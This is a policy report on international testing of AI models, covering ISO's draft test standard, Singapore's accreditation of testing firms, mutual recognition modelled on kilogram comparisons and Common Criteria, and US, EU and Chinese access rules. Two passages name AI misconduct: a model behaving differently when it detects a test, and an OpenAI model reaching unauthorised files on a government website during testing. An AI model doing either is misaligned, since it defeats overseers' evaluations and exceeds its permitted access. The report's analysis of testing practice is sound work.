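The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's digital policy agency, first developed testing tools for domestic use. Its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, works with companies on AI testing and supplies Moonshot, the evaluation software. In January 2026 IMDA published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit covers five main risks, with suggested tests for each and guidance on interpreting the results, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Part 8 builds on the starter kit and the AI Verify toolkit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new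 global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

#### The proposal

The proposal, posted on the website of the British standards body BSI as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, argues that testers use inconsistent methods and that Part 2 and similar documents are too general to explain how to test a chatbot. As evidence of good practice, it cites the Network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute, and the Moonshot and Inspect software. The institutes' work therefore reached ISO's drafters through a country's proposal, even though the institutes have no formal liaison with SC 42.

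The proposed standard covers benchmarks and red-teaming, and would explain what each can and can't show. It applies only to systems that take in and produce text, and it leaves out some technical attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data.

The proposed standard would set out what testers need to cover and how to approach the evaluation, but not technical numbers such as a minimum number of prompts. Leaving these numbers out should help the standard last, but it also means that two testers could both follow it and produce results of very different quality.

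If a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 85% of 50 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 95%. With 1,000 prompts, it runs from about 83% to 87%. A minimum number of prompts might be wasteful for some tests and too low for others. The standard could instead set a maximum margin of error for each purpose and let testers work out how many prompts they need. For a margin of five percentage points, they would need about 385 prompts in the least favourable case, where about half the answers are acceptable.

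#### Where it stands

In February 2026, the Singapore official Lee Wan Sie said she hoped to get testing methods through ISO within a year. In April, her government hosted SC 42's full meeting, which was due to discuss the proposal. Enterprise Singapore said the organisers expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. It also called Part 8 the first international standard of its kind for generative AI.

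In June, ISO still listed Part 8 as a registered project at stage 20.00, the start of the working-draft phase, although a working group had prepared a draft. Part 8 is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible, so it may not need all the voting that a full standard requires. But even ISO's shortest normal schedule would make Lee's one-year target hard to meet.

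Part 8 also depends on unfinished documents. It is meant to build on Part 7, whose scope includes planning and running red-team exercises on any kind of AI, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from Serbia's standards body. Work on Part 7 began in April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from the German standards body, still lists it as an approved work item. If Part 7's terms or methods change, Part 8 will have to change too.

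#### Singapore did not wait

While ISO was drafting, Singapore began using its method to judge testing firms. In May 2026 it announced an accreditation programme that charges no application or accreditation fee. Assessors use guidance such as the starter kit to check whether a firm is technically competent, and they also check whether it is financially sound. The first five firms qualified in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

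So the last step on the route, referring to the method, came before ISO had adopted it. This helps the drafters, who can learn from the five firms which instructions are unclear or too expensive to follow. But Singapore's guidance and ISO's text may diverge, and the firms may then have to show that their work meets both.

The guidance already covers more than Part 8. On the day it named the firms, IMDA released a second starter kit, for AI agents. Testers who follow it check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. These checks don't fit easily into Part 8, which is for systems that only exchange text. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, contributed to the kit.

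Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, argued in May that running public questions or standard jailbreak prompts is only a start, because testers must adapt their work to each product's data, tools and likely attackers. Testing firms earn money from customised work, so he has an interest in making this argument. But he is probably right about agents, which supports a standard that specifies the testing method rather than the prompts. Under such a standard, a customer still couldn't rank two products by comparing the scores in their test reports.

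### Crosswalks and machine-readable records

A method can also spread without becoming a formal standard if testers can use a crosswalk to see which requirements it meets in other frameworks. In 2023, NIST and IMDA published a crosswalk that matches Singapore's AI Verify framework with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that has done a check under one framework can look up the corresponding part of the other.

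The Network's guidance contains the start of a crosswalk, since it matches one of its terms with NIST's and refers to the evaluation duties in the EU's Code of Practice. A full crosswalk would show which records from an automated test could help a company meet each of those duties. But a crosswalk only shows that two requirements cover the same subject, and a European regulator may still want stronger evidence than an American customer does.

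In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) go further and propose a "risk manifest", a file that software can read and that travels with an AI system from country to country. They compare it to a nutrition label. Their example is a fictional model that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Its manifest lists the origin of the training data, two measures of bias and the energy used. It also includes a warning that nobody has validated the system for children, and links the system to the EU's high-risk category and to a function in NIST's framework.

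The file would not settle which measure of bias is right. One of its figures is a ratio of 0.87 between groups, which the developer would report only once. If the file described hiring software, an American employer could see that this ratio passes the four-fifths rule, and an employer elsewhere could judge it under a different law.

Developers could report false figures. A digital signature can prove that nobody altered a file after the developer signed it, but not that the figures in it were true. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to rerun the evaluations on the same data. They also want developers to explain their choice of measures, which would make it easier to notice when a company has picked the most flattering ones.

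They expect critics to say that the format would lag behind AI and favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. They propose a stable core that changes every few years, with smaller modules that change faster. One file should also cost a small company less than separate reports for several countries. That seems reasonable if governments accept the file in place of their own forms, but if they require both, companies will have more paperwork.

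The proposal has a larger gap for frontier models. The measures it specifies in most detail are bias, energy use and the origin of data, none of which shows whether a model could help with a cyberattack. It includes fields for vulnerabilities and threats, but a tester would need to add the benchmark version, the harness, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the margin of error. A single risk category also suits a hospital tool better than a general-purpose model, whose risks depend on how people use it.

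The most promising part of the proposal may be how it would spread. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It became a common requirement in the United States without a treaty, after an executive order and government purchasing rules called for it. Governments could similarly ask suppliers for AI test results in one format, starting with the items the Network already tells testers to record, while ISO is still working on the method.

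## Could one country accept another's test results?

Singapore's accreditation scheme and ISO's unfinished test method should help a regulator understand a foreign test report, but the regulator might still repeat the test. Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept each other's results or certificates instead. Measurement laboratories and IT security agencies have done this since the late 1990s, but no such agreement appears to cover safety tests of frontier models.

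A country can accept another's test results without accepting the decisions that country bases on them. If a Singaporean tester finds that a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, a European regulator could trust the figure and still set a stricter limit than Singapore does. Agreements to recognize test results should be easier to negotiate than common rules, because each government can still set its own limits.

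### What recognition requires

Countries need a common method, or their tests will measure different things. They need some assurance that each other's testers are competent. Competent testers can still get different answers, so countries also need proof that the results agree. They also need a rule for withdrawing trust from a tester whose work gets worse.

According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the April dialogue on AI governance named common taxonomies, benchmarks and conformity-assessment procedures as the building blocks of mutual recognition. These cover the method and perhaps the testers' competence. The list lacks a rule for withdrawal and proof that results agree, which measurement institutes have been collecting for more than 25 years.

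### How do countries know a tester is competent?

In most industries, countries rely on accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to check a laboratory's staff, equipment and records, whether its methods work, and how it estimates the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test it lists, so a laboratory accredited to test toys can't claim that accreditation when it tests chatbots.

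Accreditation bodies also assess each other, so regulators do not need to inspect foreign laboratories themselves. According to ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* (2025), 121 bodies covering 122 economies had signed the main recognition arrangement by October 2025. The arrangement is now run by a successor organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI). Its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* (2026) lists a separate recognition date for each of the Czech body's activities, including 2000 for testing, 2012 for inspection and 2019 for organisers of proficiency tests. Recognition of the Czech body's work on testing therefore did not automatically extend to inspection.

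A laboratory could seek accreditation for testing AI models with its own method if it can show that the method works, so accreditation can't replace a common method.

Proficiency tests would help with AI. In these tests, an organiser gives many laboratories the same item and compares their findings. The item could be a set of 200 transcripts that experts have already marked, or a model with known faults planted in it. The comparison would show which laboratories find the problems and expose those whose automatic judges are too lenient. Organisers could start before ISO finishes its method.

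### How measurement institutes compare kilograms

On 14 October 1999, the United States and 37 other countries signed an arrangement to recognise each other's measurement standards and calibration certificates. NIST's *Global Accord To Strengthen Measurement Links Across Borders* explained that exporters sometimes had to retest products for foreign markets because nobody could link measurements made in different countries.

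The terms are in *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards* (2003), from the CIPM, the committee that supervises the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). National institutes take part in "key comparisons", in which they measure the same object or send objects to one laboratory that compares them. BIPM then publishes the difference between each institute's result and a reference value, along with the uncertainty of that difference. Each institute must also have a quality system, and its peers review the accuracy it claims.

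An institute must publish how far its result is from the reference value, but the two don't have to match exactly. If a large difference persists, it is recorded in the public database, and the institute must either claim less accuracy or stop offering the service. An institute can leave the arrangement with six months' notice.

The arrangement creates no legal obligations and doesn't bind regulators. Kuanbayev (2026), in *CIPM MRA*, describes it as a technical foundation on which governments can build agreements about trade and regulation.

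#### Three rounds of weighing

Since May 2019 the definition of the kilogram has used a constant of physics instead of a metal cylinder in France. Any institute with the right equipment can now make its own kilogram, so institutes have to check that their kilograms agree. In 2017, when they combined eight measurements of the constant, some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, far more than chance would normally produce.

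The institutes ran key comparisons in 2019, 2021 and 2024. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the third. To enter, an institute needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms, a peer-reviewed paper about its equipment and evidence that its results were reproducible. Ten institutes took part, including those of the United States, China, Japan and Germany. Each measured one or two of its own 1 kg weights and sent them to BIPM, which compared them with each other and with its own. The institutes checked their weights before and after the trip, in case the mass had changed on the way.

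The results of two of the most precise institutes illustrate such a comparison. The figures, taken from *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026), are differences from BIPM's own unit of mass in micrograms. The last column treats the two institutes' errors as independent.

| Year | Canada | Germany | Gap | Gap in standard uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
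| 2019 | −3 ± 12 | −40 ± 13 | 37 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | +4 ± 11 | −46 ± 14 | 50 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | +10 ± 12 | −19 ± 14 | 28 | 1.5 |

In 2021 the two institutes disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties could easily explain, but by 2024 the difference could reasonably be explained by chance. The institutes published the gap even though 50 micrograms is only 50 parts in a billion of a kilogram, too little to affect everyday trade.

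Until the results agree well enough, every institute has to use a "consensus value" for the kilogram. The average of the three rounds would have moved this value by 7.9 micrograms. To keep the value stable, the responsible committee had allowed itself to limit each change to 5 micrograms, and it applied this limit to the value that took effect on 1 March 2026. Even in mass measurement, the shared value is partly negotiated, and AI testers who want to share results will probably have to negotiate too.

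#### What this would mean for AI

The institutes' most useful practice for AI testers is to publish their differences. If two safety institutes knew that one usually reports scores five points higher than the other's on a certain kind of test, a regulator could allow for the difference, and the scores wouldn't need to be identical.

Open-weight models would suit such comparisons because every institute can download the same files and confirm with a digital fingerprint that they match. No constant of physics can supply a "true" value for a dangerous capability, but in similar cases, where a reference value isn't appropriate, the CIPM arrangement lets institutes publish only the differences between pairs of laboratories. With this approach, AI testers could all agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all used the same lenient judge.

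A benchmark's keeper could protect secret questions much as BIPM protects its own weights. Handling can change a weight's mass, so BIPM uses six of its 12 working standards for everyday calibrations and checks them once a year against three others. Every five years, it checks those three against the final three, which it uses for almost nothing else. The benchmark's keeper could give testers one set of questions for regular use and hold back two others. If models' scores rise on the regular questions but not on the reserved ones, the regular questions have probably leaked.

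CIPM (2016) acknowledged that the system requires significant resources, counting almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 listed measurement services. To limit the burden, regional organisations run their own comparisons, and institutes that take part in both a regional comparison and the main one link the results. Singapore could provide that link for AI testers in Southeast Asia.

### How countries recognise IT security certificates

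The Common Criteria arrangement is a closer precedent because its members test software as well as hardware. The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A vendor states what the product is meant to protect against. A licensed laboratory, normally accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, examines the product. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

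Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates, and a larger group signed a new arrangement in May 2000. About 30 countries now take part. Experts from other members periodically watch a certification body at work to check that it still applies the standard properly.

The standard has seven levels of assurance. Evaluators do fairly simple checks of the product and its documents at the lowest level, and need a formal mathematical treatment of its design at the highest. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4, but in July 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2. Recognition above that now depends on a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests for one type of product, which members' experts write together.

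At higher levels, results depend more on the individual laboratory's judgement, so they are harder to compare. Members therefore narrowed recognition to work they could expect others to do in much the same way. A smaller group of European countries, with closer ties and a longer record of working together, also recognised high-level certificates for smart cards and similar devices.

A member can still reject a recognised certificate if accepting it would break the member's own laws, or if the product will protect classified information. The certificate also covers only one version of the product in a specified configuration. If the vendor later fixes a security flaw, a buyer may have to choose between the certified version that still has the flaw and a fixed version that isn't certified.

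Safety institutes could similarly limit recognition to each other's automated question tests, for which the Network already has shared guidance, and leave out red-teaming and uplift studies until they agree on how to do them. The agreement would be modest because the tests it covered would be the least informative about how people might misuse a model. But it would let institutes with small budgets spend their time on the harder tests.

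### When agreement is misleading

An AI model, unlike a kilogram weight, may behave differently if a prompt looks like part of a test. Two laboratories could therefore get the same reassuring score and both be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Mutual recognition could make this problem worse. A second country that runs its own test may use different tasks and notice behaviour that the first country missed. If it accepts the first country's result instead, that behaviour goes unnoticed. An agreement on AI should therefore let each country run spot checks with its own tasks, and require it to tell the others about any surprising result.

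Models also change much more often than weights, sometimes without any change in the product's name. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 dialogue favoured continuous assessment partly for this reason. Because an expiry date alone would not be enough, a recognition agreement would need to state which changes end a report's validity, and developers would have to announce those changes.

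### What have governments tried so far?

#### Singapore's sandbox and accreditation

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot to pair organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. By May, it had paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms from around the world, according to the foundation. A permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025. Its aims include informing new testing standards and helping a market for AI testing to develop, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

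The accreditation scheme followed because buyers had no clear definition of a qualified tester. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must show again that it is competent. This gives the scheme a simple way to withdraw trust. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the first five firms are recognised only for specific kinds of testing.

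The scheme deals well with the question of competence within Singapore, but it has two limits as a basis for recognition abroad. Its published criteria refer to IMDA's own starter kit and don't mention ISO/IEC 17025, so the existing agreements between accreditation bodies don't obviously apply. Firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore, so a skilled Kenyan firm that wanted to work only in East Africa would have to seek accreditation elsewhere.

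In 2025 IMDA and NIST published another crosswalk, which maps Singapore's framework for generative AI to NIST's. The AI Verify Foundation says the crosswalk will make it easier for companies to meet their safety obligations in both countries, but the crosswalk doesn't commit either country to accepting the other's test results.

#### Outside auditors in American states

California's AB 1405 and Illinois' SB 315 both call for outside auditors. The California bill, introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct. Such a register could help a foreign regulator identify auditors with poor records.

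But an auditor may only check whether a company followed its own safety framework, without testing the model. A foreign regulator reading the audit would still not know whether the model could help a hacker. And if each US state keeps its own register of auditors with its own conditions, an auditor from Singapore may have to qualify separately in several states.

#### A proposal for the G7

Chan, Alden and Bjola (2026), in *G7 France*, asked G7 leaders to accept each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents, such as those used for autonomous cyber defence or to support military decisions. They argued that this would reduce the dangers of fragmented rules even without full harmonisation, and that agreement would become harder as countries grew dependent on particular companies' products.

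The proposal has the steps in the wrong order, since governments should agree on how to test agents before they promise to accept each other's results. Chan, Alden and Bjola themselves note that no agreed international standards exist for assessing agents before deployment. Without such standards, a government would be promising to accept whatever test another government chose.

Military systems would also be a poor place to start. Even Common Criteria members, who have cooperated since the 1990s, can refuse each other's certificates for products that protect classified information. A customer-service agent with access to a payment system would be a better first case, because governments could exchange full transcripts. Tanner and colleagues' account of the Évian summit mentions no agreement to accept assessments.

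### From Singapore to Brussels and Nairobi

Suppose a developer hires an accredited firm in Singapore to test whether its model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The firm reports that, with the safeguards on, the model gave useful help on 6 of 300 tasks. The developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office in Brussels and to a bank in Nairobi that is thinking of buying an assistant built on the model.

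Even within Singapore, the testing firm's accreditation may not cover the tests in the report. The accreditation programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, and it recognises each firm only for certain competencies. If these don't include testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, the firm's accreditation gives little reason to trust this report.

| Question | In Brussels | In Nairobi |
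|---|---|---|
| Must the recipient accept the report? | No. The AI Office can treat it as evidence and ask for more | No. The bank can accept any report it likes |
| Does the accreditation count? | Not automatically, since the EU has no rule that recognises Singapore's scheme | Only if the bank finds it convincing |
| Is the method good enough? | Doubtful. The Code of Practice also expects testers to try as hard as a real attacker would | Partly. The firm didn't test the bank's own system |
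| Can the recipient see the tasks? | Only under a special arrangement | Almost certainly not |
| Does the report cover the current model? | Only if the developer has changed nothing important | The same, and the assistant may use another version |

The report could still help show the AI Office that the developer had used an independent evaluator, as the Code requires. But the Office would probably refuse to treat it as conclusive on cyber risk. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to carry out conformity assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU, but that provision covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

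#### The secret tasks

The firm can't safely publish the 300 tasks because they may contain working methods of attack. But a regulator who can't see the tasks doesn't know whether they were hard enough. A result of 6 out of 300 is encouraging if the tasks resemble the work of skilled attackers, but nearly worthless if most models refuse them anyway.

The firm could send the tasks privately, unless it got them from a government that forbids this. It could also invite European officials to read them in Singapore. The AI Office could give the firm 50 tasks of its own to run alongside the original 300. If the model did much worse on the new tasks, the AI Office would know not to rely on the original ones.

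Common Criteria members keep a laboratory's full technical report confidential. A public certification body reads it and publishes a shorter report, and the other members rely on that body's judgement. Singapore's AI Safety Institute could do this for AI tests. Both it and the AI Office belong to the Network, but the Network has no procedure for members to accept a test because another member has vouched for it.

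#### The wrong test for the bank

The bank faces fewer legal obstacles, but the firm's report may not cover the risk the bank is most concerned about. The firm tested whether the model would help someone attack other people. The bank mostly needs to know whether an attacker could use the assistant to steal its customers' data, which depends on the tools and records the bank connects to the assistant. The AI Verify Foundation warns that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover differences in deployment, integration with other systems or later changes, and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk.

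On a panel at a Singapore conference in October 2026, Gracie Lin of the crypto exchange OKX argued that companies shouldn't repeat work that developers and independent evaluators have already done, but need enough access to test models for their own uses (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*). The Nairobi bank could follow this advice by relying on the Singaporean report for the model's general behaviour and hiring someone to test the finished assistant in Kiswahili as well as English.

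Belgium would accept a Kenyan certificate for a metal weight much more easily. Belgium's measurement authority signed the measurement arrangement in October 1999 and Kenya's standards bureau joined in November 2002, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants*. If the certificate covers a service on the published list, the Belgian authority recognises it without weighing the object again.

### What could a country with no institute rely on?

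Most countries have no safety institute. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the October conference that every country should have some minimum safety infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys its AI. He also called for minimum testing standards, like those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors. That would help, but a small government has to decide what to buy before any of it exists.

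A government can rely more safely on a foreign report of failure than on one of success. If a competent tester publishes a transcript in which a product gives away private data, the product can fail in that way, and buyers anywhere should ask whether the developer has fixed it. The government should still check whether the tester had removed the product's safeguards. A clean report shows only that one tester found no problem with certain tasks, languages and settings.

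It can give a clean report more weight under certain conditions:

- Another tester, in a different country and with no financial link to the first, got a similar result.
- The report names the exact version tested, and the supplier's contract requires it to disclose later changes.
- A public body that has seen the secret tasks confirms that they were suitable.
- The tests included the languages that people will use, or the government has paid for a small local check.

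A country can do all of this without a national institute, but someone in its government has to understand the reports. A tester's accreditation is useful background, but it isn't evidence that a particular model is safe.

A small country could also join a recognition agreement without doing any testing itself. The Common Criteria arrangement has members that accept certificates but don't issue them. Britain moved into this group in 2019, so the group includes countries with expertise. A similar category for AI would let small countries see confidential summaries, receive warnings about withdrawn reports and perhaps have a say in which languages testers cover.

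Countries that later want to run their own tests could start with one or two. The Dominican Republic joined the measurement arrangement in July 2026, nearly 27 years after the first signatories, according to BIPM's *La République dominicaine adhère au CIPM MRA* (2026). Its institute can now take part in comparisons and list the services it does well. An AI institute in a small country might begin by checking how well automatic judges mark answers in its language, which larger institutes can't easily do without local help.

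## How do US, Chinese and EU policies limit joint testing?

Even if every country accepted a tester's results, the tester would still need access to models. Almost all the leading models are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments largely control whether foreign testers can examine them before release. The EU has fewer frontier developers, but it has strong legal powers over companies that sell models to Europeans. Joint testing therefore depends on export controls, security policies and market rules that governments mostly wrote for other purposes.

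### Who tests models in the United States?

No US federal law requires developers to let the government test a frontier model before release. The American centre, CAISI, relies on agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, but Meta has not signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. They did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every frontier developer.

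On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a second channel with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

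The order does little for foreign testers. A British or Japanese institute can't repeat a classified test. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but the order makes no provision for sharing them with other governments. It also gives NIST, the agency that works with foreign institutes in the Network, only a consultative role, so NIST will not hold the most sensitive results. In August, Tanner and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the new access would feed into the centre's evaluations or run alongside them. By October the centre had some part in the framework, according to CNA.

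Caution about sharing is reasonable, even with allies. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing model details and threat data together in federal systems could attract attackers. Each foreign government that received the same material would have another copy to protect.

Foreign partners also have to consider who runs the American centre. The Information reported that around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reports that critics feared officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others hoped that working closely with the White House would bring the centre more influence and money.

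The centre has stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes its methods, including a November draft on uplift. Other institutes can therefore compare their procedures with the centre's, but they can't check their results against the centre's unless they exchange results privately.

### The June order to Anthropic

Ten days after the President ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the department told the company to suspend access for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United ...". The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

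Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying with the directive, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. The directive did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). The company said officials had given it no specific details of their security concern (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

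Taken literally, such an order would stop the UK institute's staff and any foreign researcher at an American testing firm from testing either model. An exemption for allied safety institutes would solve this, but Anthropic mentions none in its description of the order.

Tanner and colleagues report that in July many members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. The US had set up the initiative to bring these countries closer to American technology.

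The White House accord of late September leaves open whether foreign institutes can test American companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which contains voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA. The companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but a company can meet that promise by hiring an American firm, and the government could still object if it chose a foreign institute.

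### Britain's lost access

The American restriction on Britain's AI Security Institute shows how quickly a government can interrupt testing between allies. It is hard to say when the restriction began. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September and did not give it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had been clear that nobody outside the United States had access.

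Politico reported later that month that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

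These accounts don't give the date of the office's request, so it may have come before or after Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Officials may already have been involved. When Anthropic launched the model, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story.

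A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official said the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". However, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with the official's account only if American testers had finished with Astra first. The policy resembles the June executive order, under which the government sees a covered model before other trusted partners do, but the official did not mention the order in the quoted remarks.

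The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Two British government pilots, for example, used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But Britain needs that time too, and if it receives a model only on release day, its officials start looking for flaws when everyone else does.

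The practical effect beyond Mythos 5.1 is uncertain. ITPro connected the request with three models released on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had confirmed this. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Network's published joint tests would not have been affected much, since most of the models they covered were open-weight.

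The political effect was more obvious. The news showed other governments that even the best-funded institute depended on the US government's permission. British officials played it down, but it came the same week that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the UN General Assembly, proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety.

The restriction ended, at least publicly, within six weeks of the Mythos 5.1 release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

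Narayan was confident about future access, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A written agreement between the two governments could set out how long an American review may take and which models it covers. Without one, the institute can plan a joint test of an unreleased model and lose access before the test begins.

### What can the European Commission demand?

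The European Commission depends less on voluntary cooperation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission normally begins by requesting documentation and other information about a model, which Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows it to require from the developer. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code.

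The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, these powers apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and the Act does not require companies to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. If Anthropic had wanted to sell Mythos 5.1 in Europe while an order like June's was in force, European law could have required it to give the AI Office access to the model, and American law could have forbidden it from doing so. The company would probably have kept the model out of Europe, and the AI Office would then have had little basis for demanding access.

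Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, CNA reported. Her claim is easier to defend for models on sale than for those still in testing. During a test, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website. The same could happen to a European ministry, and the Commission's strongest powers might not yet apply to the model.

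European law also limits what the AI Office can pass on. Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. Most of the Network's other members are research or advisory bodies rather than regulators, so on a strict reading even such an agreement might not cover them. The AI Office can still take part in joint tests of open-weight models, as it did in the 2025 hacking exercise, because it doesn't need its legal powers to obtain those models.

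The easiest solution may be to ask the developer to let the AI Office and another institute test the same version under one confidentiality agreement. A company that wants to sell worldwide has some reason to agree, since one long test would cost less than two. It would hesitate if European officials could use the results to fine it, so the agreement would have to state which findings the AI Office may use for enforcement.

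### China's tests and invitations

China's government can require checks before a chatbot reaches the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require any provider whose service could shape public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a company that only develops a model or offers it only abroad.

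These checks cover political content that the state prohibits, along with matters such as discrimination and privacy. British and American tests measure different things, so a Chinese approval gives another country little information about whether the model could help with a cyberattack. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, but they must keep state and commercial secrets confidential.

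China has no single institute equivalent to Britain's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, tests models and drafts standards. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025, links existing universities, laboratories and state bodies and represents them abroad. So a foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would have to find out which organisations could obtain the model and which could approve the work.

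In July, the academy invited others to pool evaluation resources through the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, according to Tanner and colleagues. The initiative could help countries that have no tests of their own, especially in languages that American benchmarks cover poorly. Before joining, these countries should ask who will choose the questions, where the transcripts will be stored and whether participants can publish results that embarrass a Chinese company.

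China has put more diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the headquarters is planned. None was a major Western democracy and few were African. Officials present the organization as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Participants in a closed dialogue that month thought it looked good but offered few clear commitments. Unless it gains a testing programme, it is more likely to spread Chinese technology than to produce results that other countries can check.

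For now, foreign testers can learn more about Chinese AI by downloading models. Chinese companies have released many with open weights, which any institute can test without the Chinese government's permission. Some participants thought commercial pressure was pushing companies towards staged releases, in which only selected users get a model at first. If that continues, the Network will have less information about Chinese models when it needs it most.

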